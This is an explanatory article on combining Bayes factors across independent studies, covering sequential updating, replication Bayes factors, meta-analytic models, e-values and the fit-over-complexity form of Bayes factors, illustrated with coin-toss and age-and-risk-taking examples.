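# Combining Bayes factors from independent studies into one cumulative verdict

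## What a Bayes factor is and why studies of one theory differ

A Bayes factor is the probability of a set of data under one hypothesis divided by the probability of the same data under another. It measures how far a study favours one hypothesis over the other. Kass and Raftery (*Bayes Factors*, 1995) trace the method to a 1935 paper by the British scientist Harold Jeffreys and note that Alan Turing arrived at it independently at about the same time. Its use in psychology has grown steadily since the mid-1990s.

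One study rarely settles a question, so researchers want to know what several studies show together. In 2013 Rebecca Kuiper and colleagues proposed combining the Bayes factors of separate studies into one measure of support for a theory, even when the studies had little in common except the theory. They named the method Bayesian evidence synthesis. The combined figure is easy to calculate, but its meaning depends on what went into each study's Bayes factor.

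### A single study, worked through

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and sees eight heads. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair, so the probability of heads, θ, is exactly 0.5. The rival hypothesis is that the coin has some bias of unknown size, so θ could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data at one value of an unknown quantity, or parameter, here θ. For eight heads in ten tosses, it is 45 × θ⁸ × (1 − θ)², where 45 is the number of orders in which eight heads and two tails can occur. The likelihood is 0.044 at θ = 0.5, 0.302 at θ = 0.8, and about 0.001 at θ = 0.3.

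A prior distribution describes how plausible each value of the parameter is before the data come in. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, all the plausibility is on 0.5. Under the bias hypothesis, the analyst has to choose a prior, and the simplest option is a uniform one, which makes every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood at each value, then rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is after the data. For the bias hypothesis, the posterior peaks at 0.8 and has about 97% of its weight above 0.5.

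The Bayes factor also requires the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data under a whole hypothesis. It is the average of the likelihood over every value the hypothesis allows, weighted by the prior. Ly, Etz and colleagues (2018), in *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating*, interpret it as a measure of how well a hypothesis predicted the data. The fair-coin hypothesis allows only one value, so its marginal likelihood is the likelihood at 0.5, which is 45/1024 or 0.044. For the bias hypothesis it is 1/11, or 0.091, because a uniform prior makes all eleven possible counts, from no heads to ten, equally probable.

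Dividing 0.091 by 0.044 gives a Bayes factor of about 2.1 for bias, so eight heads in ten tosses are roughly twice as probable under the bias hypothesis as under the fair-coin hypothesis. An analyst who picked the best value of θ after seeing the tosses would get a much larger ratio, 0.302 to 0.044, or nearly 7. The Bayes factor is smaller because the uniform prior also gives weight to values such as 0.3, at which eight heads almost never occur, and these lower the average.

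The Bayes factor describes the evidence in the tosses. What someone should believe about the coin depends also on the prior odds, the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities before the data. Bayes's theorem connects them:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

A person who starts at even odds ends with odds of about 2.1 to 1 for bias, which is a posterior model probability of 2.07 / (2.07 + 1) = 0.67. A sceptic who gives bias only a 10% chance has prior odds of 1 to 9, reaches posterior odds of 0.23, and ends with a posterior model probability of 0.19. Their conclusions differ because their prior odds differ, but both use the same Bayes factor from the ten tosses. A posterior model probability depends on which hypotheses are compared, so a poor hypothesis can have a high probability if the others are worse. It differs from the posterior distribution, which concerns the values of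 θ within one hypothesis.

Analysts often take the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, which I. J. Good called the "weight of evidence". For the coin it is 0.73. Zero means no support either way, and swapping the two hypotheses only changes the sign. On the rough verbal scale that Kass and Raftery recommend, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", one between 3 and 20 is positive evidence, one between 20 and 150 is strong, and anything higher is very strong. In logs the boundaries fall near 1.1, 3.0 and 5.0. The coin's 0.73 is in the lowest category, so eight heads in ten tosses are very weak evidence of bias.

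The choice of prior can move a result across such a boundary or close to it. Heck, Boehm and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Applications of the Bayes Factor in Psychological Research*, imagine an experiment on extrasensory perception in which 40 people each guess which of two cards hides a picture, and 26 guess correctly. With a uniform prior on the success rate, the Bayes factor against pure chance is 1.16, which is almost no evidence. If the prior instead reflects a belief in a weak effect, with a success rate between 0.50 and 0.60, the same data give 2.83. The Bayes factor rises because the alternative hypothesis has become more precise, in a direction that the data support.

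### One theory, several hypotheses

A theory in psychology or medicine is usually stated in ordinary language, and an analyst has to turn it into a statement about parameters before doing any of this arithmetic. Two studies can translate the same theory differently. Van Wonderen, Zondervan-Zwijnenburg and Klugkist (2024) illustrate this in *Bayesian evidence synthesis as a flexible alternative to meta-analysis* with the claim that willingness to take risks falls with age. One study records each participant's age in years and fits a regression line, so the theory becomes the hypothesis that the slope is negative. The other sorts participants into three age groups, so the theory becomes the hypothesis that mean willingness falls from each group to the next older one.

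Each of these is an informative hypothesis, one that constrains the parameters as the theory predicts. An analyst can compare it with three alternatives. The null hypothesis is that there is no effect. The unconstrained hypothesis lets the parameters take any value, including those the theory predicts. The complement covers everything the informative hypothesis rules out.

| Hypothesis | Slope study | Age-group study |
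|---|---|---|
| Informative | The slope is negative | Young mean above middle mean above old mean |
| Null | The slope is exactly zero | The three means are equal |
| Unconstrained | The slope has any value | The three means have any values |
| Complement of the informative hypothesis | The slope is zero or positive | The means follow any other pattern |

In the past, researchers mostly compared the null hypothesis with the unconstrained hypothesis. In *Combining Support for Hypotheses over Heterogeneous Studies with Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, Volker and Klugkist (2023) review the criticisms that an effect is seldom exactly zero and that researchers rarely expect "no effect". An informative hypothesis lets researchers test what they actually expect.

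However, the ordering hypothesis in the table is more demanding than the slope hypothesis. Suppose the three groups are the same size, with evenly spaced ages, and their mean scores are 5, 6 and 3. A straight line through these means falls by one point per group, so the slope hypothesis looks right, but the predicted order fails because the middle group scores highest. Three means in the predicted order always give a falling line, so evidence for the ordering supports a more specific claim than a downward trend.

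### Why researchers do not simply repeat the same study

Some of this variety is accidental, since people analyse the data they have, but much of it is deliberate. In a direct replication, researchers repeat a study's methods as closely as they can with new participants. For the slope study, that would mean using the same questionnaire and the same regression. A conceptual replication tests the same theory with a different operationalisation, meaning different measures, design or analysis. An example would be replacing the questionnaire with a gambling task and the regression with a comparison of three age groups.

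Volker and Klugkist explain why science needs both direct and conceptual replications. When a direct replication agrees with the original study, the original result is less likely to be a fluke, but it could still come from a flaw in the method, which the replication copies. If older people tend to understate their risk-taking on questionnaires, repeating the questionnaire will show the same false decline with age. A conceptual replication uses a different method with different weaknesses, so a result that appears with both methods is more likely to reflect the phenomenon itself.

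The boundary between the two is not sharp. Elsherif and Evans, in the glossary entry *Direct replication*, decline to draw a clear line and recommend describing the relevant differences between a replication and its target. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, go further and define a replication without requiring repetition, as any study whose possible outcomes would all count as diagnostic evidence about an earlier claim. Their definition fits this subject well because it requires establishing that a study bears on the claim, which an analyst assumes when combining unlike studies.

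Research on risk shows how much can depend on that assumption. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, collected 358 measures of risk preference from long-running surveys. Some ask people whether they are generally willing to take risks. Others ask how often they do something risky, such as drinking alcohol in the past week. The rest are tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst. If all of these captured one trait, people who scored high on one would tend to score high on the others. But the average correlation between measures was 0.17, and between measures of different types it was around 0.1 or lower.

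The evidence that risk-taking falls with age depends on how risk-taking is measured. *Life-Course Trajectories of Risk-Taking Propensity* (2023), which analysed 26 longitudinal samples totalling 187,733 respondents, found that self-reported risk-taking falls with age, though this varied considerably between samples and areas of life. Tisdall, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of Age Differences in Risk Preference, Impulsivity, and Self-Control*, gave many kinds of measure to the same 148 people, aged 16 to 81. Self-reports and reports from people who knew them pointed to a decline with age, but behavioural tasks, hormone levels and brain scans mostly showed no age effects. A reviewer who gathered only laboratory tasks might therefore drop a theory that questionnaires support well.

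### What ordinary meta-analysis needs

Meta-analysis, the standard tool for combining studies, averages their effect sizes. It weights each study's estimate by one divided by the estimate's variance, which measures imprecision. Suppose one study finds older adults 0.30 standard deviations below younger adults in risk-taking, with variance 0.01, and another finds them 0.10 below, with variance 0.04. The weights are 100 and 25, and the average is −0.26. Most meta-analysts also allow the true effect to differ from study to study. They estimate the variance of the true effects and add it to each study's own variance, which makes the weights more equal. If that extra variance were 0.03, the average would move to −0.23.

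This kind of pooling lets small studies provide stronger evidence together than any does alone, and it estimates the size of the effect. It also requires every study to express its effect on the same scale. The slope study's result is a change in questionnaire points per year of age. The age-group study's result is three means, perhaps in pumps of a balloon, and no single number among them expresses their order. Formulas can convert some effect sizes into others, but van Wonderen and colleagues point out that they do not cover every case and often rest on strong assumptions. Sometimes no conversion could help, as in a project they cite on children's self-control problems. Its theory ranked four kinds of informant by how many problems they would report: the children themselves, then mothers, fathers and teachers. No cohort had ratings from all four, so each could test only part of the ranking.

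Even a successful conversion can leave an average that is hard to interpret. Mata, Josef and colleagues (2011), in *Age differences in risky choice*, put 29 laboratory comparisons of younger and older adults on one standardised scale. Older adults took more risk than younger ones, by 0.28 standard deviations, in a card game where players must learn which decks pay, but less risk, by 0.38, in the balloon task. Mata and colleagues favour the explanation that older adults learned more slowly. Players learn to take less risk in the card game and more in the balloon task, so slower learning would make older adults appear bolder in the first and more cautious in the second. The average across the learning tasks was again 0.28 towards more risk-taking with age, which hides the disagreement between tasks and may have little to do with anyone's taste for risk.

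Bayesian evidence synthesis does not need a common scale. For each study, the analyst writes a suitable hypothesis and computes a Bayes factor, then combines the Bayes factors, in the simplest case by multiplying them. Because a Bayes factor has no units, evidence about a slope per year can be combined with evidence about an ordering of balloon scores. The result does not estimate the effect's size, however, and van Wonderen and colleagues still prefer meta-analysis wherever studies have similar designs and measures.

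Two Bayes factors are not comparable just because neither has units, though. Volker and Klugkist warn that a change of operationalisation can change how specific a hypothesis is, and therefore the Bayes factor, so the evidence may depend more on how researchers specified their hypotheses than on whether those hypotheses are true. Van Wonderen and colleagues hold that studies need not share a prior, so long as each prior suits its own study. But *On Bayes factor functions* (2025), citing work by Nikolakopoulos and Ntzoufras, warns that multiplying Bayes factors can mislead if analysts choose the priors separately, with no common structure or shared effect size. Combining a Bayes factor from the slope study with one from the age-group study therefore requires a method whose result depends on the relation between age and risk-taking, not on the choice between a slope and an ordering.

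## Two ways to update on a second study

Every method of combining Bayes factors carries the probabilities of the hypotheses forward from one study to the next. The methods differ on whether to also carry forward what the first study showed about the parameters. That choice can reverse the verdict, and it depends on whether the studies measure the same quantity.

### The chain rule

Let D₁ and D₂ be the data of two studies, and let H be a hypothesis with one parameter θ that governs both. The marginal likelihood of the two data sets together is the average, over the prior π(θ), of the product of their likelihoods:

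P(D₁, D₂ | H) = ∫ P(D₁ | θ) P(D₂ | θ) π(θ) dθ

By Bayes's theorem, P(D₁ | θ) π(θ) equals P(D₁ | H) times the posterior for θ after the first study. Substituting this, and moving P(D₁ | H) outside the integral because it does not depend on θ, gives the chain rule:

P(D₁, D₂ | H) = P(D₁ | H) × P(D₂ | D₁, H)

The last factor is the second study's likelihood averaged over the posterior from the first. Dividing the result for one hypothesis by the result for its rival gives the same rule for Bayes factors:

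BF(D₁, D₂) = BF(D₁) × BF(D₂ | D₁)

In Bayesian sequential updating, each study's posterior for the parameters becomes the next study's prior, and the final Bayes factor is the one an analyst would get by pooling all the data.

Multiplying Bayes factors that were each computed from the original prior uses BF(D₂) where BF(D₂ | D₁) is needed. Nikolakopoulos, Edmar and Ntzoufras (2021), in *Bayesian Evidence Synthesis for the common effect model*, point out that this treats the marginal likelihood of the full data as the product of the marginal likelihoods of its parts, which is wrong when all the parts share a parameter. The multiplication is exact if each study has its own parameter and the priors on those parameters are independent, because the first study then contains no information about the second study's parameter.

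### One coin or two

In the earlier coin example, eight heads in ten tosses gave a Bayes factor of 2.07 for bias. If a second study also finds eight heads in ten, multiplying the separate Bayes factors gives 2.07 × 2.07, or about 4.3.

The chain rule gives a larger figure. After the first study, the posterior under the bias hypothesis favours values of θ near 0.8, and averaging over it gives eight heads a probability of 0.219, compared with 0.091 under the original uniform prior. The fair-coin hypothesis has no unknown parameter, so the probability of eight heads under it stays at 0.044. The second study's Bayes factor is therefore 0.219 / 0.044, or 4.98, and the total is 2.07 × 4.98, or 10.3.

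If the second study finds two heads in ten, its separate Bayes factor is again 2.07 by symmetry, and the product is still 4.3 in favour of bias. But a coin that probably lands heads about 80% of the time should hardly ever give two heads in ten. Once updated on the first study, the bias hypothesis gives that result a probability of only 0.0057, so the second study's Bayes factor drops to 0.13.

| Second study | Product of separate Bayes factors | Second study's Bayes factor, given the first | Bayes factor for the pooled tosses |
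|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads in 10 | 4.3 for bias | 4.98 | 10.3 for bias |
| 2 heads in 10 | 4.3 for bias | 0.13 | 3.7 for a fair coin |

Both columns of totals are correct, but under different assumptions about the coins. The pooled figure applies if the experimenter tossed the same coin in both studies. Ten heads in twenty tosses is exactly what a fair coin gives on average, so the evidence favours fairness. The product applies if the experimenter tossed a different coin in each study. It compares the claim that both coins are fair with the claim that each has its own bias, of unknown size and direction. One coin that favours heads and another that favours tails fit the second claim well.

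When the two results agree, the product of the separate Bayes factors understates the evidence about a single coin. The bias hypothesis is penalized in full twice for allowing values such as 0.3, although the first study had already made those values implausible.

### Replication Bayes factors

Sequential updating suits a direct replication, where both studies should be measuring the same effect. Verhagen and Wagenmakers proposed a replication Bayes factor in 2014 that compares two predictions for the new data, one from a sceptic who assumes no effect and one from a proponent who uses the original study's posterior as a prior. Their method required approximating that posterior with a normal curve and was hard to extend to complicated designs. Ly and colleagues used the chain rule to simplify the calculation. They divided the Bayes factor for both data sets together by the Bayes factor for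 the original, which gives the replication Bayes factor, BF(D₂ | D₁).

They check this on two experiments by Krupenye and colleagues, who tested whether great apes look in anticipation towards where someone wrongly believes an object is. In the first experiment, 20 of 30 apes looked there first, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.153 against chance. In the second, 17 of 22 did so, and starting from the first experiment's posterior gives a Bayes factor of 16.448. The product, 18.965, matches the Bayes factor of 18.961 for the pooled looks apart from rounding. Had the second experiment started again from the uniform prior, its Bayes factor would have been about 6.9 and the product about 8.0. Even the larger product deserves some caution, because 29 of the 30 apes in the second experiment had also been in the first, and the calculation treats all 52 looks as independent.

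A replication can also weaken the evidence for an effect. Damisch and colleagues reported that golfers sank 65% of their putts with a ball they believed to be lucky, against 48% for other golfers. The Bayes factor for an effect was 1.82. Calin-Jageman and Caldwell repeated the experiment with 124 people and found a difference of 2 percentage points. Ly and colleagues obtain a Bayes factor of 0.318 for the two studies together and divide it by 1.82 to get 0.175. The new data are 5.7 times more probable if there is no effect than if the original finding holds.

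The division works only if the two studies are similar enough. Ly and colleagues imagine a reaction-time experiment whose replication finds the same effect, but with every participant 150 milliseconds slower. Pooling the raw data would inflate the variance and make the replication look like a failure. Centring each data set on its own mean solves that problem. No similar adjustment would help with the two studies of age and risk-taking, because one concerns a slope per year and the other an ordering of three means, so they share no parameter. Volker and Klugkist describe sequential updating as infeasible when studies are too heterogeneous.

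### Three models of what studies share

Effects can be identical across studies, different but related, or wholly unrelated. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues and Mulder and van Aert (2025), in *Bayes factor hypothesis testing in meta-analyses*, distinguish three models on this basis.

| Model | True effects | Null hypothesis | How to add a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common effect | Every study has the same effect, θ | θ = 0 | Chain rule |
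| Random effects | Each study's effect comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ | μ = 0 | Chain rule, carrying forward μ and τ |
| Fixed effects | Each study has its own effect, θᵢ, and no distribution links them | Every θᵢ = 0 | Product of separate Bayes factors |

Multiplying the studies' Bayes factors is valid only under the fixed-effects model. The names are confusing because many writers use "fixed effect" for the common-effect model, as Ly and colleagues do when they compare their method to a fixed-effects meta-analysis.

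The models can give very different results for the same data. Suppose two studies each estimate an effect with a standard error of 0.1. Suppose also that the effect under test (the shared effect, the average effect or each study's own effect, depending on the model) has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and that τ is known to be 0.2 in the random-effects model.

| Model | Estimates of 0.3 and 0.3 | Estimates of 0.3 and −0.3 |
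|---|---|---|
| Common effect | 951 for an effect | 7.1 for the null |
| Random effects | 1.5 for an average effect | 3.3 for the null |
| Fixed effects | 220 for effects | 220 for effects |

Under the common-effect model, two matching estimates act like one more precise estimate, and two opposite ones cancel out. The random-effects model gives much weaker evidence, because if true effects typically vary by 0.2 between studies, two estimates of 0.3 are unsurprising even when the average effect is zero. The fixed-effects figure is 14.8 × 14.8 in both columns, because each study gives strong evidence that its own effect differs from zero, whatever its direction.

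Mulder and van Aert found the same pattern in a simulation with an average true effect of zero. With moderate variation between studies, the fixed-effects model gave very strong evidence against its null hypothesis, while the other models gave mild evidence for theirs. The fixed-effects result was correct, since the individual effects did differ from zero. But the fixed-effects null hypothesis requires every effect to be exactly zero, so it becomes stricter with each new study. Mulder and van Aert therefore advise against the product of Bayes factors when the question is about an overall effect, as it usually is in a meta-analysis. They see a use for it when effects have different scales, provided that experts judge the combination meaningful.

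The choice between common-effect and random-effects models also matters, because wrongly assuming a common effect exaggerates the evidence for the true hypothesis, and wrongly assuming random effects understates it. Mulder and van Aert reanalysed five trials of whether early exercise after breast cancer surgery affects seroma, a build-up of fluid. The evidence was mild and inconclusive under every model except the common-effect one, which was probably wrong because the trials' results varied considerably. Mulder and van Aert recommend hybrid models, which use the data to estimate how much variation to allow for.

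Even when a common effect is plausible, published reports may not include the raw data needed for pooling. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues propose combining the studies' test statistics, with their signs, and converting the total into one Bayes factor. When they split simulated samples of 1,000 observations into two, five or ten parts, this method closely reproduced the Bayes factor for the whole sample. A version without the signs did badly. It understated the evidence for the null hypothesis when there was no effect, because it treated two opposite deviations the same as two matching ones.

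### Many small studies of one effect

The product can also go wrong when every study agrees, if each is too small to detect the effect. Mulder and van Aert credit this point to Rouder and Morey, who responded in 2011 to a dispute over extrasensory perception. Daryl Bem had reported nine experiments as evidence that people can sense future events. Wagenmakers and colleagues computed a separate Bayes factor for each of ten comparisons in those experiments and found little support. Rouder and Morey noticed that all ten went in the direction Bem predicted. If the direction of each comparison is treated as a coin flip, that agreement alone favours an effect by about 93 to 1.

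They illustrated the problem with four simulated experiments of 100 observations each, in which the true effect was 0.2 standard deviations. Three of the Bayes factors favoured the null hypothesis and one favoured an effect. Their product was 0.092, or about 11 to 1 for the null, but pooling the same 400 observations gave 54 to 1 for an effect. A sample of 100 cannot reliably distinguish an effect of 0.2 from zero, and when the data are ambiguous, the null hypothesis has a small advantage because its predictions are more precise. Multiplying the Bayes factors compounded this advantage into fairly strong evidence for a false hypothesis.

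The same inflation occurs in real data. Wagenmakers, Verhagen and Ly, in *How to quantify the evidence for the absence of a correlation*, analysed nine replication studies by Donnellan and colleagues, which fell into two groups of very similar studies. For one group, the product favoured the null hypothesis by about 1,207 to 1, but the pooled data favoured it by only 16 to 1. For the other, the product favoured it by 2,188 to 1 and the pooled data by 30 to 1. In both groups, the product overstated the evidence for the null about 75-fold.

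Rouder and Morey's solution assumes a common effect size, multiplies the likelihoods of all the test statistics at each possible effect size, then averages the product over the prior only once. In the simulated example this gave 49 to 1, close to the pooled figure. They then applied it to Bem's data, restoring some null results that Bem had left out of his final tally and dropping three experiments in which the predicted direction was unclear. The Bayes factor for an effect was 1.57 with erotic pictures, 3.23 with neutral material and about 40 with other emotional material.

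They remained unconvinced. Someone who began with odds of a million to one against extrasensory perception should still hold odds of 25,000 to one against it after a Bayes factor of 40. Later evidence supported their caution. In *Correcting the Past* (2012), Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues repeated the procedure of two of Bem's experiments seven times, with 3,289 participants, and failed to reproduce his result. Across all the replication attempts they could find, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Combining Bayes factors correctly cannot make up for flaws or selective reporting in the studies.

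### Updating the hypotheses but not the parameters

All these corrections require the studies to share some effect on a common scale. Volker's *Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* adds that the analyses must also have the same functional form (the same kind of equation). Kuiper, Buskens and colleagues devised the method in *Combining Statistical Evidence From Several Studies* (2013) for studies that meet neither condition. The only remaining requirement, which Kuiper had stated in *Model Selection Criteria* (2011), is that the variables of interest measure the same concept in every study.

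This is Bayesian evidence synthesis, in which the parameters start afresh in each study and only the probabilities of the hypotheses pass from one study to the next. An analyst begins with a prior probability for each hypothesis, P₀(Hᵢ). In each study k, every hypothesis has a Bayes factor against the unconstrained hypothesis, BFᵢₖ. After K studies, the posterior model probability is

P(Hᵢ | D₁, …, D_K) = P₀(Hᵢ) × BFᵢ₁ × … × BFᵢ_K / S

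where S is the sum of the same expression over all the hypotheses compared, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Doing the calculation one study at a time, with each study's posterior model probabilities as the next study's prior ones, gives the same result.

The coin example shows how the method works with more than two hypotheses. The coin may be fair, biased towards heads (any θ above 0.5 equally plausible) or biased towards tails (any θ below 0.5 equally plausible). *BayesCombo*, a guide to software that uses the method, suggests giving zero, positive and negative effects a prior probability of 1/3 each. For eight heads in ten tosses, the Bayes factors against the unconstrained hypothesis are 0.48 for a fair coin, 1.93 for a bias towards heads and 0.065 for a bias towards tails.

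| Stage | Fair | Biased towards heads | Biased towards tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any study | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After 8 heads in 10 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| After a second study with 8 heads | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.001 |
| After a second study with 2 heads instead | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Stating a direction removes much of the earlier oddity, because two opposite results no longer add up to evidence of bias and the fair coin comes out ahead. It would be further ahead, at 0.65, if the analyst knew that all twenty tosses came from one coin and pooled them. The synthesis carries forward the probability that the coin favours heads but discards what the first study showed about how strongly. The 0.94 in the table measures support for the joint hypothesis that each study's own hypothesis holds in that study, which here means that both coins favour heads.

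Kuiper and colleagues applied the method to four studies of whether people's trust in social and economic exchange depends on their earlier exchanges with the same partner. Such studies can differ in both their outcome and their main predictors. The trust results were fairly clear-cut, and the paper adds five hypothetical situations in which the separate studies give less clear answers. Twelve years later, *Network Control Effects on Trust* (Volker, Buskens and Raub, 2025) reported that evidence consistently confirms hypotheses about learning within a pair of partners.

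Klugkist and Volker (2025) compared this method with sequential updating in *Bayesian evidence synthesis for informative hypotheses* and found that the choice between them depends on the question. An analyst should carry the parameters forward to learn whether one particular effect exists, but can let them start afresh to learn whether a theory holds in each of several different settings.

### The order of studies and the decision to run another

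Neither method's final answer depends on the order of the studies. Evidence synthesis multiplies the studies' Bayes factors, and the product is the same in any order as long as the studies are independent and the analyst fixes the priors in advance. Sequential updating gives the Bayes factor for the pooled data, which is the same whichever study comes first.

Under sequential updating, the credit given to each study depends on the order. In the ape experiments, the experiment with 20 looks out of 30 contributes a factor of 1.15 if it comes first. If it comes second, it contributes 2.7 and the other experiment contributes 6.9, for the same total of about 19. So it makes little sense to ask how much evidence a study adds without saying what came before it.

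The results of earlier studies also affect whether later ones are run. A promising result attracts follow-ups, and a firm one discourages them. This is a problem for significance tests. If a meta-analyst tests at the 5% level after each new study, the chance of eventually rejecting a true null hypothesis rises above 5%. Mulder and van Aert add that a single meta-analysis can have this problem too, because its studies may have been run only as a result of earlier findings.

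Some Bayes factors avoid the problem because they are e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a null hypothesis whose average is at most 1 whenever that hypothesis is true. For the coin, the Bayes factor for bias ranges from 0.37 for five heads to 93 for ten heads or none. If the coin is fair, the average Bayes factor is the sum of each count's probability times its Bayes factor. The fair-coin probability cancels, so each of the eleven products is 1/11 and the average is exactly 1.

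This limits false alarms, because a non-negative quantity that averages at most 1 reaches 20 at most one time in twenty. Rejecting the null hypothesis at a Bayes factor of 20 therefore keeps the false alarm rate to 5% or less. For ten tosses the rate is only about 0.2%, because only ten heads or ten tails give a Bayes factor above 20.

The guarantee still holds when researchers use earlier results to decide whether to run another study, which statisticians call optional continuation. Suppose a researcher runs a second study only if the first looks promising. If the null hypothesis is true, the second study multiplies the running Bayes factor by a number that averages 1, whatever the first study found. So no rule for when to continue can raise the average above 1, and the chance that the running Bayes factor ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The guarantee does not cover studies that researchers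 ran but never reported.

Mulder and van Aert prove that Bayes factors for the common-effect and fixed-effects models are e-values, whatever the prior on the effects, when the null hypothesis sets every effect to zero and the standard errors are known. Under the random-effects model, the null hypothesis leaves the variation between studies unknown, so a Bayes factor is an e-value only if its average under the null is at most 1 for every possible amount of variation. In their simulations, some standard priors came close to meeting this condition, while a prior concentrated on small amounts of variation violated it more clearly.

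Many informative hypotheses raise the same difficulty because analysts often compare them with a complement that contains many parameter values. For example, an analyst might compare the hypothesis that a coin favours heads with the complement that θ is 0.5 or less, using a uniform prior on each. If the coin is exactly fair, the complement is true, yet the Bayes factor for a bias towards heads averages about 6.8 over repeated sets of ten tosses. A product of Bayes factors against complements still measures evidence in the Bayesian sense, but a threshold of 20 no longer guarantees an error rate of at most 5%.

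## How fit and complexity make up a Bayes factor

Bayesian evidence synthesis starts from each study's Bayes factor against the unconstrained hypothesis. For a hypothesis about a direction or an ordering, that Bayes factor is the fit, a proportion that depends mainly on the data, divided by the complexity, a proportion that depends on the prior. The way an analyst phrases a prediction therefore affects the Bayes factor before anyone has looked at the results.

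### Deriving the ratio

Klugkist, Kato and Hoijtink (2005), in *Bayesian model selection using encompassing priors*, specify only one prior, for the unconstrained hypothesis, and derive every other prior from it. Suppose a theory requires the parameters θ to lie in some region R, such as all positive values. The prior under the theory is the unconstrained prior with everything outside R cut away. What remains has to add up to one again, so the analyst divides it by c, the share of the unconstrained prior that lay inside R:

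π(θ | H) = π(θ | Hᵤ) / c inside R, and 0 outside it

The marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over this prior:

P(D | H) = (1/c) × ∫ P(D | θ) π(θ | Hᵤ) dθ, taken over R

By Bayes's theorem, the product inside the integral equals P(D | Hᵤ) times the unconstrained posterior. P(D | Hᵤ) does not depend on θ and can move outside. That leaves the integral of the posterior over R, which is f, the share of the posterior that agrees with the hypothesis. So P(D | H) = P(D | Hᵤ) × f / c, and dividing by P(D | Hᵤ) gives

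BF = f / c = fit / complexity

The coin example from the earlier sections confirms the result. A uniform prior has half its weight above 0.5, so the hypothesis that the coin is biased towards heads has a complexity of 0.5. After eight heads in ten tosses, 0.967 of the posterior lies above 0.5. The Bayes factor is 0.967 / 0.5, or 1.93, the same as the average likelihood gives.

Under the unconstrained hypothesis, c is the probability that the constraint holds before the data are seen, and f is the probability that it holds afterwards. The Bayes factor is f/c, the factor by which the data change that probability.

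The formula also avoids the need to compute marginal likelihoods, which is often hard. Klugkist and colleagues instead drew 100,000 sets of parameter values from the prior and 100,000 from the posterior, and counted how many satisfied each hypothesis. In their paper, the symbols c and d stand for the reciprocals of complexity and fit. Gu, Mulder and Hoijtink (2018), in *Approximated adjusted fractional Bayes factors*, simplified the task further by approximating both distributions with normal curves. Their software needs only the parameter estimates and their covariance matrix, which describes how imprecise the estimates are and how their errors are correlated.

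### What complexity measures

The word "complexity" misleads many readers. In ordinary English, a hypothesis with many conditions is complex, but here it has low complexity because few parameter values satisfy all its conditions. The unconstrained hypothesis has no conditions, so it has the highest possible complexity, 1. "Permissiveness" would be a better name. Even specialists use "complexity" both ways. Volker and Klugkist, for example, call hypotheses that combine many constraints "fairly complex" and a few pages later give such hypotheses the smaller complexities.

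A prior that is symmetric around zero puts half its weight on each side, so a hypothesis that predicts only a direction, such as a negative slope of risk-taking on age, has a complexity of 1/2.

*bain*, a set of teaching slides by Hoijtink, van Lissa and colleagues named after their software, suggests finding the complexity of a prediction about three means by counting the orders it allows. Three means can fall in six orders. The prediction that the young score highest, then the middle-aged, then the old, allows one of them. The prediction that the young score highest, with the other two in either order, allows two. If the prior treats the means alike, the six orders are equally probable, so the complexities are 1/6 and 1/3. Klugkist and colleagues point out that 1/6 does not depend on the shape of the prior, as long as every mean has the same one independently of the others. Under such a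 prior, four means in a fixed order have a complexity of 1/24.

Three coefficients that should all be positive have a complexity of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8, but only if their prior treats them as uncorrelated. Default priors usually copy the correlations of the estimates, and then the orthant formula applies. An orthant is the region in which every parameter is positive. For three parameters with a normal prior centred on zero and correlations r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃, its probability is

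c = 1/8 + (arcsin r₁₂ + arcsin r₁₃ + arcsin r₂₃) / 4π

Volker and Klugkist simulated regressions with six predictors, every pair of which correlated at 0.3. Because the predictors overlap, an overestimate of one coefficient tends to come with underestimates of the others, and the coefficient estimates correlate at about −0.14. Each arcsine is then also about −0.14. Their sum is −0.42, and dividing by 4π gives −0.034, which lowers the complexity from 0.125 to about 0.09.

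Positive correlations between the estimates raise the complexity. Suppose an experiment compares three treatments with one control group, and all four groups are the same size. The three estimated differences share the control group's error, so they correlate at 0.5, and the formula gives a complexity of 1/4. Counting gives the same answer, because "every treatment beats the control" means that the control has the lowest of the four means.

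The complexity of one hypothesis can therefore vary between data sets. Mulder (2026), in *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses*, tested the same form of prediction, that one effect is larger than another and both are positive, on data from an experiment and from a survey. Its complexity would be 1/8 (0.125) if the estimates were uncorrelated and equally precise. It was 0.102 in data on whether people perceive discrimination against a female job applicant and 0.087 in German data on attitudes towards immigrants. The two values differ because the predictors correlated differently.

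### A worse fit can give a larger Bayes factor

Because the Bayes factor divides by complexity, a specific hypothesis can have a larger Bayes factor than a vaguer one that agrees with more of the posterior. Suppose a study of risk-taking has three equal age groups whose observed means are evenly spaced in the predicted order, with the young and the old 1.28 standard errors apart. A standard error is the typical size of an estimate's error. With little prior information, the posterior probability that the young mean exceeds the old one is about 0.9. The probability that all three true means are in the predicted order is only about 0.5, because the middle group's true mean could easily lie outside the other two.

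| Hypothesis | Fit | Complexity | Bayes factor against the unconstrained hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young above old | 0.9 | 1/2 | 1.8 |
| Young above middle above old | 0.5 | 1/6 | 3 |

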